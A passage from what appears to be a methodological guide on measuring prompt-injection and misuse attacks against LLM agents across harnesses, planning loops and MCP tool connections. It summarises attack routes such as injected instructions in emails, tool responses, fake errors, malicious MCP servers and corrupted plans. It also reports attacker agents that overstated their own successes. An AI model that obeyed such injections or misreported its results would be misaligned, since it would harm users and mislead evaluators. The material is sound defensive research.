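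Giving each design the same number of attempts is necessary but may not be enough. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated search that found no successful attack against most of the configurations tested, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper treats this as a failed search and makes no claim of robustness against adaptive attacks. Results in *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) support this caution. Two existing methods scored 0% against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, while a better-prepared attacker reached 93.8% and 45.0% within ten attempts per case, and 69.6% and 18.3% with a single attempt.

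For each architecture, the tester should run a separate search for attacks with the same attacker model, knowledge of the target and number of attempts. Reporting the ASR after one attempt and after all attempts shows how much repeated attempts raise it. If a search never succeeds against one design, the tester should try a different method before calling that design safe.

### Hidden differences in the Lasso Security study

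A test can follow most of these rules and still compare the wrong thing. In 2026 the cybersecurity firm Lasso Security studied how much a harness affects attacks by AI agents. It varied the attacker's harness, not the target's, so its results do not show which harness resists attacks better. They are still useful here because the same hidden differences could distort a test of targets.

According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026), Lasso ran five attacker models in two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each of the ten combinations attempted 20 missions, such as extracting confidential data, against simulated applications. Lasso repeated each mission five times per combination, for 1,000 runs in all. It kept the prompt, tools and targets the same, told the attacker to use only one tool, and sent all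 requests through the same gateway and content filters.

*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports almost the same average attack success rate for two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK, but the gap varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 performed nearly identically in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals, but it was better at extracting system prompts with one harness and at producing harmful content with the other. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in roughly 24% of attacks with deepagents and 1% with the Claude Agent SDK.

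The Kimi result came from a compatibility problem. The Claude Agent SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so other models need a translation layer. With deepagents, Kimi averaged 14.3 turns per attack and won 22 times. Through the translation layer, it averaged 1.0 turn and won once. If the same fault affected a target agent, it would stop after one step and look very secure. Researchers could detect the problem by comparing the number of turns per run or by including a model that works with both harnesses without translation.

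The shared content filter also affected the harnesses differently. On four missions, it blocked around 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents and none from the Claude Agent SDK. TechTalks attributes this to the different request formats. With five runs per mission, the filter apparently stopped nearly every deepagents attempt at those four missions, or about a fifth of all GPT-5.4's runs in that harness. Testers should log blocked requests separately from attacks that reached the target and failed.

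The models received the same prompt, but each harness added different text around it. Deepagents added 7,041 characters of its own instructions after the prompt, while the Claude Agent SDK put a short line before it and most of its text in the tool descriptions. TechTalks suggests that this placement changed which kinds of attack a model pursued, but it reports no test of moving the text within a single harness. Saving the complete request at every turn would at least let researchers see such differences.

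Lasso found that letting the attackers grade themselves would have raised the measured success rate from 25% to about 42%. Of the 303 successes the attackers claimed, 155 were false, and they missed 30 real ones. Michael Sromin of Lasso recommends using a separate judge that isn't told which harness it is grading, and planting secrets that software can match exactly.

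## Scoring outcomes and judging whether a difference is real

An attack can fail because the agent resisted it or because the agent wasn't capable of carrying it out. An attack success rate (ASR) over all attempts counts both as safety, so an agent can score better by being bad at its work. In *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, each completed 38 to 40 of 44 web attacks. Execution errors explained the differences between the agents, and similar errors caused failures on legitimate tasks, of which the agents completed 76–83%. Nothing suggested that any of the three was better at rejecting malicious requests.

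### Separating defence from inability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, built WebTrap Farm, a benchmark of 505 attacks on agents that operate a web browser. They paired each attack with a harmless task that needs the same actions. If an attack tries to make the agent download a malicious file, the paired task removes the malicious content and openly asks for a download. Each pair gets one of three labels:

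- **Attack success:** the agent carries out the unsafe action.
- **Defence success:** the agent does not carry out the unsafe action but completes the harmless task.
- **Capability failure:** the agent does neither.

With S, D and F as the numbers of attack successes, defence successes and capability failures, the three rates are:

ASR = S / (S + D)

Defence success rate = D / (S + D) = 1 − ASR

Task completion rate = (S + D) / (S + D + F)

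This calibrated ASR leaves capability failures out of the denominator. Multiplying it by the task completion rate gives S / (S + D + F), the share of all attempted attacks that succeed. Two of the harnesses that Wu and colleagues tested, averaged over seven models, show the difference:

| | Agent-E | Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated ASR | 20.2% | 42.0% |
| Task completion rate | 61.3% | 85.3% |
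| Share of all attempted attacks that succeed | 12.4% | 35.8% |

The calibrated ASR estimates how often an agent does what the attacker wants when the agent is capable of doing it. It suits an engineer who expects the agent to become more capable. The share of all attempts that succeed estimates how often these attacks would work against the current agent, which matters more to someone deploying it now.

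A drawback of the calibration is that it scores each harness on a different set of tasks. Agent-E's 20.2% covers about 61% of the attacks and Skyvern's 42.0% covers about 85%, and the attacks missing from Agent-E's score may be the ones that require harder actions. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both harnesses can complete. If every excluded capability failure had been a successful attack, Agent-E's rate would be 51.1% and Skyvern's 50.5%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much a weak agent's ranking depends on runs that provide no evidence about its defences.

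Under these labels, a successful attack always counts, but a failed one counts only if the agent succeeds at the harmless task. If an unreliable agent resists an attack and then fails the harmless task, its successful defence is not counted, which raises its ASR. Running the harmless task several times would reduce this error.

A successful attack can be ambiguous too, because the agent might have taken the unsafe action anyway. WebTrap Farm includes control pages that have a trap, such as an unnecessary credit-card field, but no injected text telling the agent to fall for it. On the prompt-injection tasks, the harness SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50.00% of the control pages and 49.37% of the pages with injected text. The injections therefore did not raise the measured rate, which a tester could not have known without the control pages.

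### Scoring by stage

A yes-or-no score doesn't show how far an attack got. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) sorts direct misuse runs into four outcomes. The table shows results for two multi-agent designs using GPT-4o, each given the same 160 requests for malicious code. In one, an orchestrator gives a detailed plan to a single executor. In the other, it sends separate instructions to three specialists.

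| Outcome | One executor | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when planning | 47.5% | 13.8% |
| Refused when acting | 13.8% | 38.8% |
| Partly done | 15.6% | 23.8% |
| Completed | 23.1% | 23.8% |

The completion rates are almost equal, but the designs fail in different ways. The three-specialist design rarely refuses at the planning stage and depends on specialists to object later, when some harmful work may already be done. Counting partly completed tasks as successes would give about 39% for one executor and 48% for three specialists, so a report should state what it counts as a success.

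Agents can engage with an attack far more often than the attack succeeds. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker achieved their goal in only 17.1%. Engagement is less serious than a completed attack, but it can lead the agent to more pages that the attacker controls.

Stage scoring can also locate a defence. Wu and colleagues divided a web agent's work into interpreting the goal, reading the page, planning and acting, then used the logs to find where each successful defence took effect. For stage j, they calculated:

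Conditional defence success rate = Dⱼ / (N − D₁ − … − Dⱼ₋₁)

Here N is the number of attacks left after removing capability failures, and Dⱼ is the number stopped at stage j. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks stop at goal interpretation and another 30 at planning. The rates are 40/100 = 40% and 30/60 = 50%, so planning stopped a larger share of the attacks that reached it, even though it stopped fewer in total. For attacks on web pages, Wu and colleagues credit the last point at which the agent went from an unsafe state to a safe one with stopping the attack. An agent can ignore an injection at one step and act on it a few steps later, so the first safe step is weak evidence that the attack was stopped.

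### Checking the judge

Software can score an attack when success leaves a definite trace, such as a click or a submitted form. WebTrap Farm records these events in the web page, so it can test commercial agents whose internal logs are private. But a scoring rule that is too broad can count legitimate actions as successful attacks. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task needed that tool. Rescoring the same 258 recorded runs by what the agent did with the tool reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 21.7% to 1.2%.

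The benchmark also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections, yet it counted all 43 as attack attempts. It reported an ASR of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. After Shaw fixed both faults, the model read the injected text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. Shaw also gave each model ten trivial tool tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, so Shaw reported its security as unmeasurable instead of reporting a low ASR.

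Open-ended outcomes, such as whether a forum post is abusive, usually need a language model as judge. Wu and colleagues checked their judge by having two people label a random 10% of the outputs, 672 in all. The two labelers agreed in 99.26% of cases, and the judge matched their consensus in 99.55%, or all but about three.

Overall agreement can still mislead when attacks rarely succeed:

measured ASR = true ASR × share of successes caught + (1 − true ASR) × false-alarm rate

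If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 2% and the judge catches every success but wrongly counts 3% of failed attacks as successes, the measured ASR is 2% + 98% × 3% ≈ 4.9%. That is more than double the true rate, even though the judge is right about 97% of the time. Testers should therefore report the judge's missed successes and false alarms separately, using a sample with enough successful and failed attacks to measure both.

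Hagag and colleagues used a second pass by a language model to flag likely scoring errors, and two researchers inspected every flagged case. As a result, they corrected 15 scores and made 20 changes to the scorer. They then checked 10% of the remaining logs and found discrepancies in 7% of that sample. They corrected those too, but the unchecked logs probably contain errors at a similar rate. Random errors mostly make differences between designs harder to detect, but a judge that makes more mistakes on long multi-agent transcripts could make designs appear to differ when they don't.

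### Is AutoGen safer than CrewAI?

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same university information system in two multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI. In each framework, they ran 13 attacks once with each of five models, for a total of 65 runs. AutoGen rejected 34 attacks (52.3%) and CrewAI rejected 20 (30.8%), a gap of 21.5 percentage points.

Chance alone could produce some of this gap. The simplest way to estimate how much is the standard error for the difference between two independent rates:

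SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.523 × 0.477/65 + 0.308 × 0.692/65) ≈ 0.084

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimated difference, from about 5 to 38 points. It excludes zero but is consistent with either a small or a very large advantage for AutoGen.

This calculation assumes 130 unrelated runs, whereas the study reused the same 13 attacks and five models throughout. Reuse often makes such an interval too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts:

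variance = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance between scenarios, W the average variance between repeated runs of one scenario, n the number of scenarios and K the number of runs of each. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across scenarios, so B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Running 400 scenarios once each then gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while running 40 scenarios ten times each gives 5 points. A tester who treated the second set as 400 independent runs would report 2.5 points, making the confidence interval half as wide as it should be. On one real benchmark with groups of related questions, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

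Reuse can also help a comparison, because an attack that is easy for both frameworks cancels out when we subtract one result from the other. Nguyen and Husain published all 130 outcomes, so we can check. The frameworks had the same result in 51 of the 65 pairings of model and attack. In the other 14, the attack succeeded in CrewAI and failed in AutoGen. But ten of these 14 came from just two models, six from Grok 2 and four from Nova Pro. The width of the interval therefore depends on the conclusion we want to draw:

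| Calculation | 95% interval for AutoGen's advantage |
|---|---|
| Treat all 130 runs as independent | 5 to 38 points |
| Compare the 65 matched pairs | 11 to 32 points |
| Treat the five models as a sample of similar models | 1 to 42 points |

The simple interval is too wide for matched pairs like these and too narrow for predicting results for other models. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between performance on a benchmark's own questions and performance on the wider set of questions like them.

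No interval can correct for doubtful scoring. Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as rejected if the agent refused, claimed to lack the ability, or got stuck passing the task between agents. Agents got stuck this way mainly with Nova Pro, the model with the highest rejection rate. One of the 14 differences comes from the study scoring an attack as successful when Grok 2, asked to search for a "secret", invented one. Another comes from a request that the paper describes as a baseline test using legitimate student data.

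Nguyen and Husain attribute AutoGen's advantage to its handoffs. An AutoGen agent must choose to transfer control and passes on the whole conversation, while CrewAI's orchestrator may rephrase a request before delegating it, which can hide signs of an attack. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying these features separately.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A tester can estimate the number of independent runs needed for each design before starting:

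n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling an ASR of 10% from one of 20% requires n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per design. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. Fewer runs may be enough with matched pairs, but more are needed if the attacks are related.

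Small tests are especially weak when attacks rarely succeed. Shaw tested GPT-5.6-Terra with and without defences on 43 attacks. One attack succeeded without a defence and none with a filter that limits the available tools. Shaw used Wilson intervals, which still work when a rate is close to zero, and got 0.4–12.1% for one success and 0–8.2% for none. The simple formula would have given the second result an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that no attack could succeed. Shaw concluded that the test could not show which defence was best.

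Repeating each attack a few times helps average out chance, but the benefit soon levels off. In Miller's example, a second run of each scenario cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repeats, running new scenarios helps more than repeating old ones.

### Near-duplicate attacks

Adding attacks to a comparison helps only if they differ substantially from one another. Seven of Nguyen and Husain's 13 attacks ask for internal details such as the agents' names, instructions or tools. WebTrap Farm's 160 malicious user prompts come from 40 basic requests, each worded in four ways.

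Attack generators can make the problem much worse. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported for Help Net Security on an experiment with two of them from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). He and colleagues ran the generators PISmith and RL-Hammer against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. The most effective kind succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and on 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

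These rates are 19 and 11 successes out of 40 tasks. The simple interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so this result alone is weak evidence that the larger collection was worse for training. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, but by only one or two tasks out of 40.

A separate measurement gives better evidence of duplication. He and colleagues used a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful attack, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete. They grouped similar strategies and scored from 0 to 1 how well the groups explained a set of attacks that neither generator had produced. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the early rounds. A generator rewarded for finding new strategies reached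 about 0.60.

For a comparison of architectures, this means that thousands of attack strings may contain only a few independent tests. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of attacks per strategy and r is the correlation between outcomes of attacks that share a strategy. If 1,000 attacks use 20 strategies, with m = 50 and r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 25.5 ≈ 39. Testers should group attacks by strategy, report the number of groups and calculate standard errors that account for the grouping.

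### Regression for larger comparisons

Comparing many configurations also increases the risk of false alarms. Six harnesses with seven models make 42 configurations and 861 possible pairs. Even if all 42 configurations were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 43 false alarms. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can run every pairwise comparison and apply a correction such as Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

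Wu and colleagues instead analysed their whole grid with a mixed-effects logistic regression. In simplified form, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + harness + model + harness × model + attack type + task

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, where p is the probability of the outcome, such as a successful attack. This keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 100%. The harness, model and attack-type terms are "fixed effects", which estimate the influence of those particular choices. The task term is a "random effect", which treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set of easier and harder ones, so the regression doesn't treat 42 runs of one task as runs of 42 unrelated tasks.

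The harness × model term is the interaction, measured here in odds instead of percentage points. Suppose a new harness raises the ASR from 10% to 20% with one model and from 40% to 60% with another. The second increase is twice as large in percentage points, but both multiply the odds by 2.25, so the interaction term would be zero. Reporting the predicted ASR for each configuration alongside the regression makes such results easier to read.

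In WebTrap Farm, the harness, the model and their interaction all had statistically significant effects (p < 10⁻⁴⁵). These effects remained significant when Wu and colleagues relabelled the capability failures in extreme ways. However, with more than 20,000 attack runs, even a small effect can have a tiny p-value, so the p-value does not show how much the choice of harness matters.

NIST found that mixed-effects models often give more precise estimates than simpler methods, but they rely on more assumptions. One is that related tasks resemble each other to the same degree in every group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the results with Miller's clustered standard errors, which do not need that assumption.

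## Testing the control loop: ReAct, planning first and reflection

A ReAct agent alternates between reading and deciding, while a plan-and-execute agent makes most of its decisions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Few studies have changed this order while keeping the model, tools and attacks the same, and their results seem to depend on where the attacker's text enters the run.

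### One injected instruction in two loops

Suppose the email agent is looking up the date of Maria's workshop to add it to the calendar, and Maria's email quotes a stranger's message with an instruction to send the user's latest invoice to an outside address. The table shows when the agent can adopt or reject that instruction. Planning has two columns because a harness can give the model the plan as guidance or enforce it in software.

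| Point in the run | ReAct | Plan as guidance | Plan enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads the email | The model chooses only its first search | The model writes three steps: find the message, read the date, create the event | The model writes the same steps, and the software stores them |
| The email enters the context | The model reads the instruction just before choosing an action | The model reads it with the plan also in view | The model reads it, but the next tool is already fixed |
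| Next action | The model can send the invoice or create the event | The model can leave the plan or follow it | The software allows only the calendar tool |
| Details of the event | The model can copy a false date | The model can copy a false date | The model can copy a false date |
| Later steps | The model can still adopt the instruction | The model can still adopt it | The model can adopt it only if the software lets it write a new plan |

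*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) calls the moment when a ReAct agent encounters the injected instruction "the worst possible time". Rejecting the instruction once is not enough, because the text stays in the context. If the model had an independent 10% chance of following it at each of four remaining choices, the attack would succeed in 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of runs. Testers should therefore record where in the run the injection appears, a factor that *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) says existing benchmarks have not examined.

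A plan that only guides the model reminds it of what the user wanted, which may make it less likely to take an unplanned action such as sending an invoice, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the sequence of actions is "locked in" before the agent processes untrusted text and stays unchanged while it works. A tester can tell the two apart by replacing the model with a script that requests a tool outside the plan. If the harness runs the call, the plan is only guidance.

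Even an enforced plan does not protect the values its steps use, such as the date of the workshop or the text of an email to the user's boss (an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Testers should therefore score added actions and altered values separately, since an enforced plan should nearly eliminate added actions but may do little to prevent altered values.

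### GrantBox: the same models with and without a plan

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, compared the two loops in GrantBox, a test environment that connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases, files, email and other personal data. A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 attack instructions, each with a plausible reason for the harmful action. For each model in each loop, the team combined every request with five randomly chosen attacks, making 500 attacks each time and 4,000 in total.

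| Model | ASR with ReAct | ASR with plan-and-execute | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% | −19.0 (−24 to −14) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% | −20.0 (−24 to −16) |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% | −9.0 (−13 to −5) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% | +2.0 (−2 to +6) |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% | −11.5 |

The paper gives no intervals, so the table uses the simple formula for independent runs. DeepSeek-v3's apparent reversal is well within sampling error. The true intervals are probably wider, because each attack appears about ten times in a set of 500. Even if they were twice as wide, the intervals for the other three models would exclude zero.

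It is less certain whether planning would help another model. If we treat these four as a sample of similar models, the interval for the average change runs from a 28-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The four models are also no longer among the leading ones.

GrantBox's harness generates a complete plan beforehand "to guide the whole workflow", but the paper describes no software that blocks tool calls outside the plan. This probably explains why so many attacks still succeeded. An enforced plan would stop any attack that needs a tool the plan leaves out. Most attacks in AgentDojo need such a tool. The 79.05% figure is therefore poor evidence about enforced plans.

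Zhang, Fu and colleagues suggest that a plan helps the model recognise injections and keep to the user's purpose. They found that models often requested confirmation before irreversible actions such as deleting data, especially with a plan. This is an advantage of planning only if the user would then refuse. Attacks that mislabelled tasks or otherwise tampered with a workspace looked less dangerous and had the highest ASR in most settings.

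Planning could also have lowered the ASR by making the agents less capable. The paper acknowledges that a plan may make it harder to handle unexpected situations, but it does not report how many honest tasks the agents completed in either loop. The effect of planning on capability is therefore unknown, and some of the 11.5 points may come from capability failures. The paper also does not report where in each run the attacks appeared, although GrantBox can place them at chosen stages. Attacks that arrived before the plan may have had a very different success rate from those that arrived after it.

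### When the attacker can write in the plan

In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) gave the attacker much more access. The test inserted a harmful step directly into the agent's plan and put it back whenever the agent revised the plan. Wang compared ReAct with a reflection loop, in which the agent writes, criticises and revises a plan, and with tree search, in which it develops several possible courses of action and keeps the best.

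| Loop | Attacks that succeeded | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27 of 54 | 50.0% | 37.0–63.0% |
| Reflection | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 51.1–77.8% |
| Tree search | 35 of 54 | 64.8% | 51.9–77.8% |

These samples are too small to rank the loops. The 95% interval for the gap between ReAct and reflection runs from about −5 to 34 points, and reliably distinguishing 50% from 65% would take about 170 runs per loop.

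The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. Three models, six tasks and three attacks should give 54 runs per loop, but the reflection loop has only 45, and the missing nine are not explained. The reflection loop's ASR could be from 54% to 70%, depending on how those nine turned out. The caption of the results table gives a total of 311 runs, but the three groups add up to 153.

Wang attributes ReAct's lower rate to the reasoning before each action, in which the model often noticed that the inserted step did not belong. This is plausible, but the test also put reflection at a disadvantage. Revising a plan helps mainly because the model can remove a bad step, and the test restored that step every time. An attacker who could influence the plan only once might succeed less often against reflection.

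An older study, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024), suggests that reflection can help or hurt depending on what the reviewing component reads. It attacked GPT-4o web agents by subtly altering a product image so that the agent received a false description of it. The attack succeeded against the plain agent 31% of the time. The study then added either an evaluator, which reviews the whole attempt and can ask for another, or a tree search that scores possible actions.

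| Agent | Reviewer gets the true description | Reviewer gets the false description |
|---|---|---|
| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| With tree search | 26% | 38% |

With 200 tasks, each of these differences from 31% could be due to chance, but intermediate results make the pattern more convincing. The evaluator never wrote feedback that favoured the attacker when it saw the true description. When it saw the false one, it approved more harmful attempts and also rejected some harmless ones, which gave the attack a second chance. Attacking the evaluator alone produced an ASR of 8%, even though the model choosing the actions saw only the true description. Testers should attack both the agent and its evaluator, because testing with an evaluator that isn't under attack can make reflection look safer than it is.

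### PEAR: the planner or the executor

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, tested a system with one agent that plans and another that carries out the plan, a simpler arrangement than an orchestrator with several specialists. The executor reports back, and the planner can then revise the plan. The team adapted 84 tasks from AgentDojo and inserted attacks into the messages between the two agents or into either agent's standing instructions. These are the ASRs for attacks that aimed at a harmful action:

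| Where the attack enters | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Planner's message to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| Executor's report to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Planner's standing instructions | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Executor's standing instructions | 70.9% | 85.2% |

The planner was usually more vulnerable than the executor, although the two tied on Gemini's standing instructions. Attacks on private data followed the same pattern, reaching 72.7% for the GPT pair and 78.5% for Gemini through the planner's initial input. Dong and colleagues think this is because a corrupted planner spreads the error through every later step, while a corrupted executor usually spoils only its own part.

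They count an attack through the executor's report as an attack on the executor, although the planner reads the report. This route is closest to ordinary indirect injection because the report contains the tool results. With the GPT pair, it worked better than attacking the message to the executor, perhaps because it let the attacker influence the next plan. With Gemini it worked worse, so the comparison between the two routes is inconclusive. The results still show that planning first offers limited protection if the planner later reads untrusted results and plans again.

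PEAR also tested four memory arrangements: no memory, memory for the planner only, separate memories for the planner and executor, and one shared memory. Memory here means the history of the current task, so the tests don't cover poisoned long-term memory. Giving the planner this history raised the share of benign tasks completed by 11 to 34 percentage points across nine pairs of models. Also giving the executor its own history changed the result by less than five points in seven of the nine pairs and added about ten points in the other two, both Gemini pairs.

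PEAR's memory tests did not measure attack success. Removing the executor's history might limit how long injected text stays in its context, with little effect on its work, but PEAR does not show whether it does. Removing the planner's history could lower the ASR merely by preventing the system from completing its tasks.

### Does the attacker's position explain the results?

Planning first seems to help when the attacker controls tool results, because the agent has already decided what to do. It seems to hurt when the attacker can shape the plan, because one bad decision then determines every later step. This explanation fits most of these findings. If it is right, the same malicious text should be more effective when the agent reads it before planning than after.

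Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, tested that prediction. Their agents reviewed material such as loan applications and product descriptions, some of which contained text meant to bias the recommendation. The experiment used GPT-5.1, 112 tasks and four loops: ReAct and three variants that add self-criticism, stored reflections or checks against outside sources. The ASR, averaged over the four loops, fell the later the text arrived:

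| When the attacker's text arrived | ASR |
|---|---|
| Before planning | 43.5% |
| After the first round of feedback | 38.7% |
| After the second round | 34.4% |
| After the third round | 29.9% |

Every condition had the same number of feedback rounds after the text arrived, so the early text's success was not simply due to fewer checks. The team also changed the initial plan while keeping the attacker's material the same. The ASR was 6.0% when the plan leaned against the attacker's goal, 17.3% when it was neutral and 45.1% when it leaned slightly towards the goal. This is the best evidence that a clean initial plan protects an agent. The ASR was lower, at 37.4%, when the plan strongly favoured the goal, perhaps because the plan's conflict with the task was easier to notice.

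Later reflection only partly corrects plans that the attacker has influenced. The first round of feedback corrected 46.0% of these plans, the second corrected 12.8% of those remaining, and the third corrected 7.1% of the rest. These rates imply that about 44% survived all three rounds, close to the measured 43.5%. The plans left after the first round might simply be harder to correct, so Zang and colleagues forced the attacker's influence to survive individual rounds. Forcing it to survive the first round raised the final ASR by 29.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the second and 3.8 for the third.

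There is much weaker evidence that planning makes an agent more vulnerable than ReAct when the attacker can shape the plan. Wang's results point that way but could be chance, and PEAR has no ReAct agent for comparison. An experiment with GPT-4o points the other way. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) corrupted the stored plan of Agent-E, a web agent with a planner and an executor, and the stored history of Browser-use, which chooses one step at a time. They tried to extract private data in 45 tasks. The most effective kind of attack succeeded in 46% of attempts against Agent-E and up to 63% against Browser-use.

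The planner apparently helped because it compared the stored steps with the user's request and rejected those that clearly did not fit. With only 45 tasks, the gap could partly be chance, and corrupting a plan may not be comparable to corrupting a history. Still, the result shows that planning can help somewhat even when the attacker writes in the plan. Relying on defences against injected web text is also dangerous. Warnings in the agent's instructions and markers around web content stopped most such injections against Agent-E, but the corrupted plans still worked in 46% of cases.

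An attacker can influence a plan through tool descriptions, without access to stored files. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model reads these descriptions before it calls any tool and again at every later step. A false description of one tool can therefore make the agent misuse another, even if it never calls the first. Both ReAct and planning agents read tool descriptions, but a ReAct agent can reconsider at each step, whereas software that enforces a bad plan will keep the agent to it.

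The missing experiment is a 2 × 2 test that runs ReAct and an enforced plan on the same model and tasks, with the same attack placed either in a tool result or in text the agent reads before planning. If the explanation is right, the enforced plan should have a lower ASR than ReAct when the attack is in a tool result and a higher one when the agent reads it before planning. If each gap were 10 points and the rates were near 50%, detecting the reversal would take about 200 independent runs in each of the four conditions. Running the same tasks without attacks would show how many each loop completes, which GrantBox leaves out.

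## Testing tool-using agents: tool connections and harnesses

Most of the text that an attacker can plant reaches an agent through its tools. How the tools connect to the agent affects who can write that text. The harness affects how much of it the model reads and whether anything checks an action before it happens. Researchers have tested both by changing the connection and by moving the same model between complete harnesses.

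### Function calling and MCP

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios against seven models that used financial and healthcare tools through either function calling or MCP. Both setups had the same models, equivalent tools and default settings. Some attacks targeted the model by putting instructions in a prompt or a tool result. Others targeted the surrounding software, for example by corrupting the arguments of a tool call, intercepting messages between components or adding an unauthorised tool.

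| Target of the attack | ASR with function calling | ASR with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 59% | 68.28% |
| The surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

The overall rates are almost exactly the unweighted averages of the two rows above them, so the ranking depends on weighting both kinds of attack equally. Function calling's ASR was 31 points higher for attacks on the software and 9 points lower for attacks on the model. If attacks on the software made up less than about 23% of the total, function calling would have the lower overall ASR.

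Gasmi and colleagues attribute the software result to the location of the tool definitions. With function calling, the definitions travel in the same requests as the conversation, so an attacker who can intercept a request can change them. With MCP, the tools run on separate servers, so an attacker has to compromise a server to change the definitions. The team thinks MCP is weak against attacks on the model because richer context passes between the agent and the servers.

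They did not vary these features separately, and the 9-point difference is only slightly larger than the gap between two cloud providers' versions of function calling. Attacks on the model succeeded 55.42% of the time on Microsoft's Azure and 63% on Amazon's AWS.

The results for multi-step attacks are harder to use because the paper gives two different sets of single-technique rates. In one set, the ASR is 56% with function calling and 60% with MCP. Combining two techniques changed these rates to 70% and 51.32%, which suggests that MCP's separate servers hinder the attacker. Elsewhere, the paper gives the single-technique rates as 45.3% with function calling and 38.7% with MCP. By those figures, function calling is more vulnerable than MCP to single techniques, and combining techniques raises the ASR for both designs.

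Attacks that chained up to five steps succeeded 91–96% of the time. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which multiplies the success probabilities of the steps. A five-step chain could reach 95% only if each step worked about 99% of the time, yet one-step chains on Azure succeeded 35% of the time. The chain rates may be based on an easier criterion than success at every step.

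### What MCP adds to the attack surface

That comparison assumes the attacker has to break into an MCP server, but an attacker can also publish one. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker runs a server and lists it on a platform where developers look for tools. The attacker then controls each tool's name, description, parameters and responses, all of which can influence the model.

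The team tested ten models on 2,000 attacks with working tools, and inspected the agent's workspace afterwards to see whether each attack had taken effect. The average ASR was 40.35%, with 12 attack types counting equally. Five of these use a single technique:

| Where the attack is | What it does | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Gives the agent an extra instruction | 20.2% |
| Tool parameter | Asks for information the tool does not need | 76.5% |
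| Tool response | Pretends to be a message from the user | 45.7% |
| Tool response | Reports a false error and demands an action to fix it | 39.2% |
| Data that an honest tool retrieves | Gives the agent an extra instruction | 20.0% |

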